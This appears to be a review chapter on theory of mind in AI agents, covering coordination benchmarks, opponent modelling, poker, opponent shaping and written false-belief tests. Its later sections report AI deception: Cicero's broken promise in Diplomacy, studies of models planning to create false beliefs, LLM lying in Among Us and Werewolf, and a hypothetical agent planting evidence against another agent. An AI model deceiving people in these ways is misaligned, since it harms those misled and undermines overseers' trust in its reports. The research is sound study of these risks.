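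A first-level agent takes Hanabi hints literally. A second-level agent interprets past moves as if a first-level agent had made them. Because first-level agents choose hints that will help a literal-minded partner, the second-level agent can infer that a hinted card is probably useful. Each higher level interprets moves in the same way, as those of the level below. This resembles orders of theory of mind, but the agent applies the same interpretation to every partner and never estimates how its actual partner thinks. Separate training runs arrive at nearly the same interpretation because they all start from the same random player. In Mirakhor's comparison, fourth-level agents averaged 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 when paired with agents from other runs.

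Training took about 24.5 billion frames of play, and the method needs a simulator that can replay alternative versions of the game. The method also prevents agents from learning a convention as they play. If Alice switched the light on for a cat ten times in a row, Bob would still treat the light as meaningless. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and consider it less serious than relying on an arbitrary code.

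### Practising with many partners

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soups. *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023) describes a cook trained through self-play that learned only to put onions in pots, because its training partner always delivered the soup. When it played with a partner that also didn't deliver soup, the pair scored zero.

The usual remedy was to train with many partners. Fictitious Co-Play, from 2021, trains several self-play teams separately and saves copies at different stages of training, so the collection includes weak partners as well as strong ones. It then trains a new agent to be a best response to the whole collection. Later methods tried to make the partners more varied.

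Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested whether more variety among partners helps, in a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They used a search program to produce partners that differed as much as possible in which kitchen tasks they did. They also replaced each newly trained agent's partner halfway through a game to test how far the agent had adapted to the first one. If it had built up expectations about that partner, its score should drop.

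| Training partners | Variety of tasks | Drop after the swap | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Trajectory Diversity | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Search for maximum variety | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The agent trained with the most varied partners performed worst. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a training population should help an agent learn to model its partners, because the drop in performance after a partner swap had a rank correlation of 0.7 with success alongside unfamiliar partners. But the correlation is based on only five populations, and it falls to 0.4 without the last one. The partners in that population also differed much less in skill than the others, so the agent may have had too little practice with weak partners.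 Moreover, a drop after a swap shows only that the agent had adapted to its partner's behaviour, which doesn't require modelling the partner's beliefs.

### Language models that write the policy

By the end of 2026, general-purpose language models had overtaken these methods in Overcooked. Chirra and colleagues gave each model the rules, a place to write and run code, and two hours to produce a policy that would work with independently written partners. The model could test its policy only in self-play and had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code. The finished policy ran without further help from the model.

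They used six kitchens from OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across the kitchens.

| Method | With its own partner | With an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 to 195 | −81 to 40 |
| Other-Play | 121 to 175 | −11 to 62 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 to 95 | 1 to 46 |
| Code written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 to 231 | 130 to 218 |

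Policies written by different companies' models also worked together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found similar compatibility in Hanabi, where teams mixing a stronger and a weaker language model scored between the two models' self-play averages. Some of the policies' compatibility may come from shared knowledge, since the models that wrote them learned from much of the same text. Memorization of the kitchens is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts and still beat every older method, and the models also did well in two new kitchens.

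The models' success with unfamiliar partners depended on the instruction to plan for strangers. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the best self-play score instead, the more capable models showed a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, so their conventions relied more on having a familiar partner. Hayler and colleagues' earlier models had failed in much simpler games despite the same instruction, but they wrote their code in one pass, whereas Chirra and colleagues' models could revise theirs. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners to test its policy against.

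The results in Hanabi are more complicated. Chirra and colleagues tested language models with two kinds of partner that are closer to people: bots trained on records of human games, and a bot that follows the H-group conventions, a published set of rules that many human players use. They also gave some of the models those conventions as text.

| Method | Self-play | Another run | Bots trained on human games | Bot using H-group conventions |
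|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of code and reinforcement learning | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The agents in the first row coordinated almost perfectly with one another but badly with everyone else, so agreement between training runs is a weak test of how well agents work with unfamiliar partners. The hybrid in the last row learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves of a policy that GPT-6 Astra wrote from the conventions. It kept the high self-play score of reinforcement learning and did best with both kinds of bot.

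### Does predicting the partner help?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of modelling the partner. Ruhdorfer tried to isolate it by training agents to play Overcooked and also to predict their partner's next action, its next goal or the activity inside its neural network. Self-play agents with this extra training became better at the game but tended to do worse with other partners, because they had learned to predict copies of themselves and become more specialised. When Ruhdorfer added the same training to methods that used varied partners, results improved on several tests.

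BEACON, the coordination project in Mirakhor's thesis, builds partner models into training for Hanabi. It starts from recorded games and proceeds in four steps:

1. A neural network groups the recordings by style of play, and the program trains one "specialist" agent on each group.
2. For each specialist, a belief model learns to guess the cards in a player's own hidden hand from the game so far. The same hint can lead to different guesses under different conventions.
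3. A new agent learns from the recordings to respond well to all the specialists.
4. The new agent then practises in live games. At many points, the program picks a specialist, fills in the hidden cards with that specialist's belief model, and simulates the next few moves with the specialist as the partner.

When playing with agents trained by other methods, BEACON averaged about 13.5 points, compared with 4.4 for Off-Belief Learning and 11.8 for Other-Play. Without the simulated branches in step 4, it averaged 11.2 to 11.6. The margins of error were around 2 points, so it is uncertain whether the branches raised the score. They more clearly reduced training, cutting the number of frames to about a third.

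Mirakhor argues that an agent must reason explicitly about other agents' hidden mental states to behave robustly among them. BEACON gives this claim limited support, because its belief models guess cards and help generate practice games. They don't give the agent information about its partner's beliefs during play.

Mirakhor also ran a study with 30 members of a board game club who didn't know Hanabi. Each played three games with each of three AI partners. They averaged 17.48 with BEACON, 17.02 with Off-Belief Learning and 2.14 with SAD. The gap between the first two could easily be due to chance. SAD did far worse with these players than with itself, where it averages almost 24.

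The most direct evidence that people benefit when an agent predicts their behaviour comes from *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Human players cooked with three versions of an Overcooked agent. The first didn't predict the person's behaviour, the second did, and the third also explicitly used its prediction to choose its actions. The third had the highest average reward in all five kitchens and the second came next, though not every difference was statistically significant. An agent that expects the person to deliver a finished soup can fetch onions for the next one instead of heading for the same soup.

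A prediction step can also do harm. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three language-model agents deliver food, medicine and security to city districts, whose health fell when supplies ran low. The researchers switched two modules on and off. One prompted the agent to predict its teammates' plans, and the other had it write down its own beliefs, which a logic program checked for contradictions.

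GPT-4o kept the districts healthy with or without the modules. Results for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B varied widely and were best with the prediction module alone. Kostka and Chudziak observed that weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and coordinated worse as a result. All five models they tested are now old, and the agents exchanged plans through a shared memory, so the task was easier than working with a stranger. The study does show that asking a model to think about others helps only if its predictions are good enough to act on.

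### What to tell whom

Partners who can talk must also work out who needs a piece of information and who mustn't have it. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 workplace scenarios, each for three to five agents, who can post to the whole group or send private messages. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan redundancies. The personnel officer knows that an employee is on protected leave and must not reveal it.

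A language model judged whether the agents shared what they should, asked the right colleague for what they lacked, got the information quickly and kept secrets. A combined score from 0 to 1 is calculated by multiplying the four results and taking a root, so a very poor result on one keeps the score low even if the others are good.

YS and colleagues compared the plain models with three scaffolds. The first was a privacy checklist, which the agent used to review its own progress and check each message for leaks. The second was a theory-of-mind "coach", a separate call to the same model that wrote notes before every turn on what each of the others knew and wanted, and what they thought about the agent. The third kept a record of the others' beliefs and updated it as messages arrived.

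| Scaffold | GPT-4o: critical privacy violations | GPT-4o: combined score | GPT-5: critical privacy violations | GPT-5: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0.153 | 8.1% | 0.526 |
| Privacy checklist | 8.8% | 0.275 | 3.8% | 0.592 |
| Coach | 1.9% | 0.319 | 5.5% | 0.621 |
| Running record of beliefs | 2.7% | 0.402 | 7.6% | 0.605 |

YS and colleagues report in their abstract that the coach cut GPT-4o's critical privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.2%. Their detailed results give slightly different figures, but the reduction is large in both. GPT-5 gained less, and it protected its secrets better with the checklist, which has no questions about other minds, than with either theory-of-mind scaffold.

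YS and colleagues tested whether the running record helped only because taking notes is useful. They replaced GPT-4o's notes about others with notes of the same length about the agent's own plans. The combined score fell from 0.402 to 0.329, and violations rose from 2.7% to 7.1%, so notes about others had a benefit beyond that of note-taking itself. But the agents with notes about themselves were better at asking for information (0.332 against 0.274), which was the weakest skill for every model. Across the experiments, in about 80% of the failures to ask correctly, the agent never asked at all.

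All the agents in a scenario ran on the same model, so the experiments don't show how well these scaffolds work with strangers.

### Is a robust policy enough?

Much of this evidence could be explained more simply if good partners just avoid relying on private agreements and cope with whatever the other does, without representing anybody's mind. Alice can remove the wall without considering what Bob believes. Off-Belief Learning interprets every partner in the same way, yet it did about as well as BEACON with Mirakhor's novices. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also report good results with human partners by changing only the training. Their method blocks off some of the game's states, which exposes the agent to a wide range of imperfect partners.

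Sometimes an agent lacks information about its partner's conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 with the bot that follows the H-group rules, and reading those rules raised its average to 20.25. Even an agent with excellent theory of mind would find it hard to infer a whole system of conventions from the hints in one game.

Robust play doesn't suit every game, though. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short instruction telling language models to avoid arbitrary conventions, and with it the models consistently removed the wall in Cat and Dog. The same instruction hurt their performance in games where partners could have built up a convention over several rounds, because the models kept choosing the safe option. Some OvercookedV2 kitchens also require partners to settle on a convention during play, so a good agent has to respond to what its particular partner does.

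Chirra and colleagues found that the written policies did respond to partners, with code that signals a convention, detects when the partner departs from it and tries another. But a rule such as "if my partner ignores the signal, switch" can do this without representing beliefs. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) likewise infers which type of strategy its teammate is using and adjusts to reduce its regret, and it collaborated well with people in Overcooked. It needs to model how partners behave, but not what they think.

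The original Overcooked doesn't distinguish these two kinds of model well, because both cooks see the whole kitchen and have little chance to form false beliefs about it. A better test would use an unfamiliar partner that has missed something, as robot B missed the porter moving the trolley. A robust robot A would slow down and wait to see which way B went, whereas a robot A that had correctly worked out what B's map contained could go south at full speed.

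## What changes when the other agent is an adversary?

Robot A can act on its guess about robot B's map because B is also trying to get past. If B gained whatever A lost, B would have a reason to mislead A and could exploit A's habit of acting on such guesses. An agent facing an opponent can look for the opponent's mistakes and take advantage of them, or it can play a strategy that is safe whatever the opponent does.

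### A bet worth one chip

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing cards for a pot of 2 chips. Bob's hand is strong or weak with equal probability, and Alice's hand beats a weak one but loses to a strong one. Bob can check, and they compare hands at once, or he can bet one more chip. If he bets, Alice can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding one chip, and then the better hand wins all the chips. Bob always bets a strong hand, but he has to decide how often to bluff by betting a weak one. The table shows how many chips Alice gains per hand on average.

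| Alice's response to a bet | Bob never bluffs | Bob bluffs with a third of his weak hands | Bob always bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Call two times in three | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always call | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

If Alice calls two times in three and Bob bluffs with a third of his weak hands, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Alice's strategy secures her 0.67 on average, even if she knows nothing about Bob.

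If Bob never bluffs, though, she could earn 1.00 by always folding. To do this, she needs a model of Bob that stays accurate. If Bob notices and starts to bluff every time, she earns nothing. Game theorists measure this risk by a strategy's exploitability, which is how far its earnings fall below the equilibrium value against an opponent who responds perfectly. Always folding has an exploitability of 0.67, always calling 0.17, and the equilibrium strategy zero.

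This guarantee holds for two players with directly opposed interests. If there are three or more players, or their interests partly coincide, an equilibrium strategy can lose when the others don't follow the same equilibrium.

### Superhuman poker without a profile of the opponent

When Bob bets, Alice can work out how likely he is to have a strong hand. If he bluffs at the equilibrium rate, the probability is $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.75$. To form this belief about his hidden cards, Alice needs to know how an equilibrium player would bet, but nothing about Bob in particular.

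Poker programs became superhuman by reasoning of this kind on a far larger scale. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) says that leading programs such as DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus aim for approximate equilibrium play, using the cards and bets in the current hand and ignoring what the opponent did in earlier hands. Their success is good evidence that an agent can beat expert opponents while modelling them very little as individuals.

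Equilibrium play still wins less than it could against weak players. Murgoci and colleagues trained a program that also reads the record of past hands, and tested it in Leduc hold'em, a six-card version of poker. Against a set of deliberately flawed opponents, it won about 1.0 big blinds per hand (the big blind is poker's standard betting unit), compared with 0.5 for a similar program without the record. It kept a clear lead against flawed opponents it hadn't met in training. But these opponents never adapted, so they couldn't exploit the program's departures from equilibrium.

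### Exploiting an opponent on a budget

The simplest compromise is to start with equilibrium play, watch the opponent, and switch to a best response later. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a method of this kind and suggests staying with the equilibrium if the opponent has shown no clear weakness by then. The switch is the weak point, because a full best response relies on the agent's model of the opponent being right everywhere, including in situations the agent has hardly seen.

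Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use a more gradual method. Their program plans against an imaginary opponent that follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible. This produces equilibrium play at $p = 0$ and a full best response at $p = 1$. Against one opponent that made small errors at many points, $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exploitability of a full best response.

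Before using a new strategy, the program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds a set limit. A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but can't raise its expected loss above the limit. Li and Huang audited 36,000 hands in three games and found no violations of the limit. A cruder program with the same model, which mixed equilibrium play with a full best response, had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's program.

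The check works because the games are small enough to search completely. Leduc poker has 936 distinct decision situations (*StratFormer*, 2026), while casino poker has vastly more.

### Shaping an opponent that learns

An opponent model usually describes what the opponent does now. If the opponent is also learning, an agent's actions now affect how the opponent will behave later, and the agent can choose its actions with that in mind. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

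Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* and tested it mainly on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Two ordinary learners, each treating the other as a fixed part of the environment, learn to defect.

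A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take one ordinary learning step, and judges its own policy by the reward it will get after that step:

$$\max_{\theta_A}\; V_A\big(\theta_A,\ \theta_B + \Delta\theta_B\big), \qquad \Delta\theta_B = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the numbers that define the two policies, $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the agents' expected rewards, and $\eta$ is the size of B's learning step. Since B's step depends on A's policy, A can change its policy to influence what B learns. To do this, A adds a correction to its usual step towards higher reward. The correction combines how much A would gain from a change in B's policy with how much A can influence that change.

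Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Defecting against such a player soon earns less than cooperating would, so even a selfish learner has a reason to cooperate. The table shows the average reward per round for each pairing.

| Agent A | Agent B | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
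| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | LOLA that expects a LOLA opponent | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An ordinary learner does better against a LOLA agent than against another ordinary learner, although the LOLA agent benefits more. Going one step deeper and modelling the opponent as a LOLA agent made both players slightly worse off.

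LOLA's basic form requires the opponent's exact policy and learning rule, which an adversary is unlikely to reveal. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that estimated the opponent's policy from its behaviour, in a game where a player loses points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. These agents took coins of their own colour about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for agents with direct access to the policy.

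Later work corrected other weaknesses. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes anticipating an opponent's next learning step from influencing it, and describes Stable Opponent Shaping, a variant that adjusts how strongly the agent tries to influence the opponent. *COLA* (2022) points out that when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes the other is an ordinary learner, so each tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself. *COLA* calls this behaviour "arrogant" and addresses it by learning update rules that are consistent with each other. The same mismatch made Mu and colleagues' order-1 agents collide. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) makes the outcome depend less on how a neural network happens to encode a policy.

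*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that language-model agents could influence each other's learning through interaction alone, without the access to the opponent's policy that the formula requires. They could do this both to take advantage of the other agent and to bring about cooperation.

### Hypotheses about a strategy, in words

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a language-model agent that works out an opponent's strategy during play. It does so in a cycle:

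1. The model reads a record of past encounters and proposes a hypothesis in plain language, such as "this player always copies my last move".
2. It uses each of its best hypotheses so far to predict what the opponent will do next.
3. After the encounter, a hypothesis earns a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct prediction or −1 for a wrong one, and its score $V$ changes to $V + 0.3\,(r - V)$.
4. Once a score passes 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. Until then, it uses its newest guess and shows the model the best earlier ones, so that it can improve on them.

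A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass the threshold of 0.7, since its score rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One wrong prediction then takes it back below 0.7, no matter how many correct ones came before. The agent therefore takes longer to trust a hypothesis than to drop it, which is sensible against an opponent who may change strategy.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-4 in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. In a two-player version of rock-paper-scissors played on a map, the agent beat the comparison agents in all nine scenarios, including one where the opponent always played the best response to the agent's previous move. Versions that proposed hypotheses without scoring them did worse. GPT-4 could sometimes work out the right strategy, but not consistently, so checking the hypotheses' predictions was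 important too.

The opponents followed fixed policies and weren't trying to fool the agent. An adversary that knew the scoring rule could behave predictably for four rounds and then switch. If every round had the same stakes, the adversary would probably lose more by setting this trap than it gained. The trap might well be worthwhile in poker, where a player can lose several small pots to win a large one.

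### Allies who are also rivals

Most real conflicts leave some room for agreement. The board game Diplomacy, set in Europe before the First World War, is a demanding example. Its seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. Only one player can win outright, but it is very hard to win without allies.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, was the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy at the level of strong human players. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, chose a plan, and used a language model to write messages that suited the plan. Its planner kept its predictions close to how people play, because a policy learned purely through self-play would have relied on conventions that no human ally knew. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and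 ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Meta designed Cicero to send messages that reflected its intentions at the time, but Cicero was free to change its plans afterwards. In a later survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues described a game in which Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to move against England and then assured England of its support.

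### Deception as planning over beliefs

A deceiver uses theory of mind to choose what the other agent will see, so that the agent forms a false belief that helps the deceiver. Suppose robot A wants the south side of the corridor to itself. It could push the trolley against the south wall while B is watching, then move it away once B has gone behind the fire door. B would keep north because it would still believe the trolley was there, and A would have deceived it without saying anything.

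In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can plan like this. A model receives a set of goals and can move people and objects between rooms. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room when it is at reception. The model has to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

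The study covered six models and 600 tasks, and 40 people did 15 tasks each. Slater and colleagues also turned every task into a story with questions about what the characters believed. The table gives the success rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. It omits two older, smaller models that almost never succeeded by acting.

| | Answering questions | Producing the belief by acting |
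|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | Not tested | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Three of the models could usually say what a character believed, but most of the time they failed to get a character to form such a belief. GPT-5 did equally well at both tasks. These models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

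True beliefs were easier to produce than false ones for both the models and the people, which makes sense because creating a false belief requires hiding something. Slater and colleagues see this as an encouraging sign for safety, but note that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. The characters in these tasks went wherever the model sent them without questioning why, so the results show that a model can plan how to create a false belief, but not that it could deceive someone who suspects deception.

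### Lying to players who are on guard

Mirakhor's thesis includes a second project, AmongUs-X, in which the other players do expect lies. It is based on Among Us, a social deduction game set on a spaceship. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and one or two are impostors who secretly kill them. When a player finds a body or calls a meeting, the group discusses what they saw and votes on whom to eject.

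Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 language models. Before and after each discussion, every player gave a probability that each of the others was an impostor. An impostor's deception score is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion of it, so a positive score means that they suspected it less after the discussion.

When each model played against copies of itself, all 21 had negative scores, from −0.005 to −0.167. Impostors still won about 26% of these games. Lone impostors won only about 7%, while pairs won 35% to 54%. In games between different models, a model's win rate as a crewmate correlated strongly with its skill at identifying impostors (0.81). Its win rate as an impostor correlated only weakly with its success at deception (0.22), so winning as an impostor is weak evidence of skill at deceiving.

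The scores don't quite support Mirakhor's conclusion that the impostors won without ever successfully deceiving anyone. Suspicion of an impostor can rise in a meeting because the crewmates pool what they saw, and a good lie might have stopped it from rising further. To measure the lie's effect, we would need to know what would have happened if the impostor had kept quiet. The simulator also warned listeners when a claim contradicted its record of players' movements, and it gave impostors a menu of three prepared lies. These conditions make it hard to lie successfully, and we can learn little from them about how well the models invent their own lies.

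### A player who wants to look guilty

In most such games, a player who looks suspicious is probably an enemy, so a model can do well by voting against whoever looks worst. In ordinary Werewolf, villagers try to vote out the werewolves hidden among them. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, which makes it risky to vote against the most suspicious player. A werewolf should be wary of voting against a suspicious player who isn't its partner, because the werewolves lose at once if that player is the Jester and is voted out.

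Each game had six villagers, a doctor on their side, two werewolves and a Jester, all run by the same model. Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of their games, although their instructions included a warning about this. In a separate comparison using GPT-4.1, the villagers won 35% of games with a Jester and all 11 games in which a seventh villager replaced the Jester.

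Mittal reads the Jester's success as a failure of theory of mind. But when a language model read the finished transcripts and guessed everyone's role, it identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than chance. Perhaps nobody could have told the Jester from a werewolf by what was said. Werewolves and Jesters both attracted far more suspicion than villagers. The werewolves also knew who their partner was, so for them a heavily suspected player who wasn't the partner was quite likely to be the Jester. Their votes are therefore better evidence for Mittal's reading than the villagers' votes are. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used ten games per condition and three older models.

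### Seeing malice where there is none

An agent that has learned to expect deception can also mistake honest behaviour for deception. Suppose one in 20 of the robots that A meets is trying to mislead it. If A recognises 90% of those and wrongly suspects 10% of the honest ones, only $0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095)$, or about 32%, of the robots it suspects are dishonest.

Some evidence suggests that language models make this error. In Mittal's games, speakers labelled which of their own statements were deceptive, and listeners rated how suspicious each statement seemed. Compared with the labels, the listeners' ratings were too high for the honest roles and too low for skilled liars. But the players knew there were liars among them, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversation.

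Unfounded suspicion is especially damaging when the other agent responds in kind. In Cross and colleagues' version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, simpler language-model agents often fell into cycles of alternating defection with partners who played tit-for-tat. Hypothetical Minds did better by forgiving some defections. With partners who began by defecting, it defected until they became willing to cooperate, then returned to cooperation. Alon and colleagues' simulated receiver, which saw a scheme behind every sincere offer, had no such way to return to cooperation.

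Li and Huang's program faces a similar risk, because a few unusual hands can look like a weakness. It departs from equilibrium only when the opponent's behaviour differs from the equilibrium by more than chance would explain, plus a safety margin. The probability of any false alarm during a session is at most 5%. Because of this caution, the program may miss real weaknesses in a short match.

### The dual-use problem

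Training an agent to teach, negotiate or detect lies may also make it better at manipulation, because a manipulator needs the same skills. A teacher has to work out what a pupil wrongly believes and choose an example that will correct it. A negotiator estimates the lowest offer the other side would accept. Someone checking a story for lies asks what the speaker would gain from being believed.

Slater and colleagues give examples of both helpful and harmful uses of theory of mind. An assistant might show a user the latest flight data so the user realises a friend will arrive late. An agent that had done something wrong might leave evidence for people to find that points to another agent, and hide the rest. Both agents choose what somebody will see in order to produce a belief. A test of theory of mind doesn't measure whether that belief is true or whose interests it serves, which is where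 the two cases differ.

The deceptive side can also improve without retraining. In half of Mittal's games, the model wrote down lessons after playing and gave them to the next game's Jester. DeepSeek-V3.1's Jester won three games out of ten without these notes and seven out of ten with them. Ten games are too few to measure the gain precisely, but the method needs only a text file. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a UK government evaluation in August 2026 had recorded potentially deceptive conduct by AI agents outside games.

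Since the useful and harmful skills overlap so much, withholding theory of mind from agents would also make them worse at teaching, negotiating and detecting lies. Making claims easy to check can provide some protection. A hospital could use its records to check a robot's reported position, much as Mirakhor's simulator checked alibis, without inferring anyone's motives. But no record can confirm what an agent intends to do next, and an agent can deceive others without making a false claim by arranging what they see, as A did with the trolley.

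## What do written tests of theory of mind show?

In a written test of theory of mind, a model reads a short story and answers questions about what a character knows, believes or will do. These tests are quick to run and easy to score, so much of the evidence about theory of mind in language models comes from them. However, they don't measure how well a model can make a character hold a particular belief. Most of the models in Slater and colleagues' study were worse at this than at saying what a character believed.

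### An example item and its controls

Here is a typical test story. Marta puts her stethoscope in the green locker and goes to lunch. While she is out, Deniz moves it to the desk drawer. Marta comes back and wants her stethoscope. Where will she look first?

The right answer is the green locker, but a model could give it without tracking Marta's belief. It might always name the first place in the story, or its training data might include hundreds of similar stories in which the person who leaves the room ends up with a false belief. A good test therefore adds other questions and altered versions of the story.

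| Question or change to the story | Right answer | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the stethoscope now? | Drawer | Losing track of the facts |
| Marta watches Deniz move it | Drawer | Always naming the first place |
| Deniz phones Marta and tells her about the move | Drawer | Assuming that anyone who was away is wrong |
| Deniz leaves the stethoscope where it is | Locker | Assuming that the object always moves |
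| It starts in the drawer and Deniz moves it to the locker | Drawer | Preferring the word "locker" |

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used 40 tasks built in this way. Each had a false-belief story, three matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model was counted as solving a task only if it answered all 16 prompts across the eight stories correctly.

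This scoring turns small differences in per-prompt accuracy into large differences in the share of tasks solved. If a model gets each prompt right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve only 19% of the tasks. At 98% per prompt, it will solve 72%. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) first reported that a January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. In the later work with 16 prompts per task, a newer version of GPT-3 solved only 20%. The stricter scoring probably explains much of the drop. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Hu and colleagues again compare to six-year-olds' performance. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that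 a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories by hand, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied with small changes to the stories. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but failed many altered versions like this one. Ullman concluded that whatever was inside such models was "probably not Theory-of-Mind".

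But a model can fail this story without being confused about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, made small changes to the transparent-container story to find out where models went wrong. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. When the story stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. Ullman's result still shows that GPT-3.5 was unreliable, but some of its errors came from missing this inference about transparent containers rather than from confusion about beliefs.

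A high score can also be misleading. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with people on several kinds of task. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, both people and models answered almost all the false-belief questions correctly. On stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it, GPT-4 struggled, while the weaker Llama 2 did at least as well as people. Further analysis suggested that Llama 2 might have tended to say that characters didn't know things, whatever the story, which is the right answer in a faux pas story.

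### FANToM, ToMBench and harder stories

Researchers designed later tests to leave less room for such shortcuts. FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses conversations in which some participants miss part of what the others say. A model scores on a conversation only if it answers every question of a given type correctly. ParaphrasedToMi rewords stories like Sally-Anne so that models can't rely on familiar phrasing, and it scores true and false beliefs separately.

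de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, collected results on both tests. The table gives percentages for two ordinary language models, followed by three "reasoning models", which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | FANToM: all questions right | ParaphrasedToMi: false beliefs | ParaphrasedToMi: true beliefs |
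|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37.9 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
| o1-preview | 44.4 | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1.9 | 99.5 | 28.5 |

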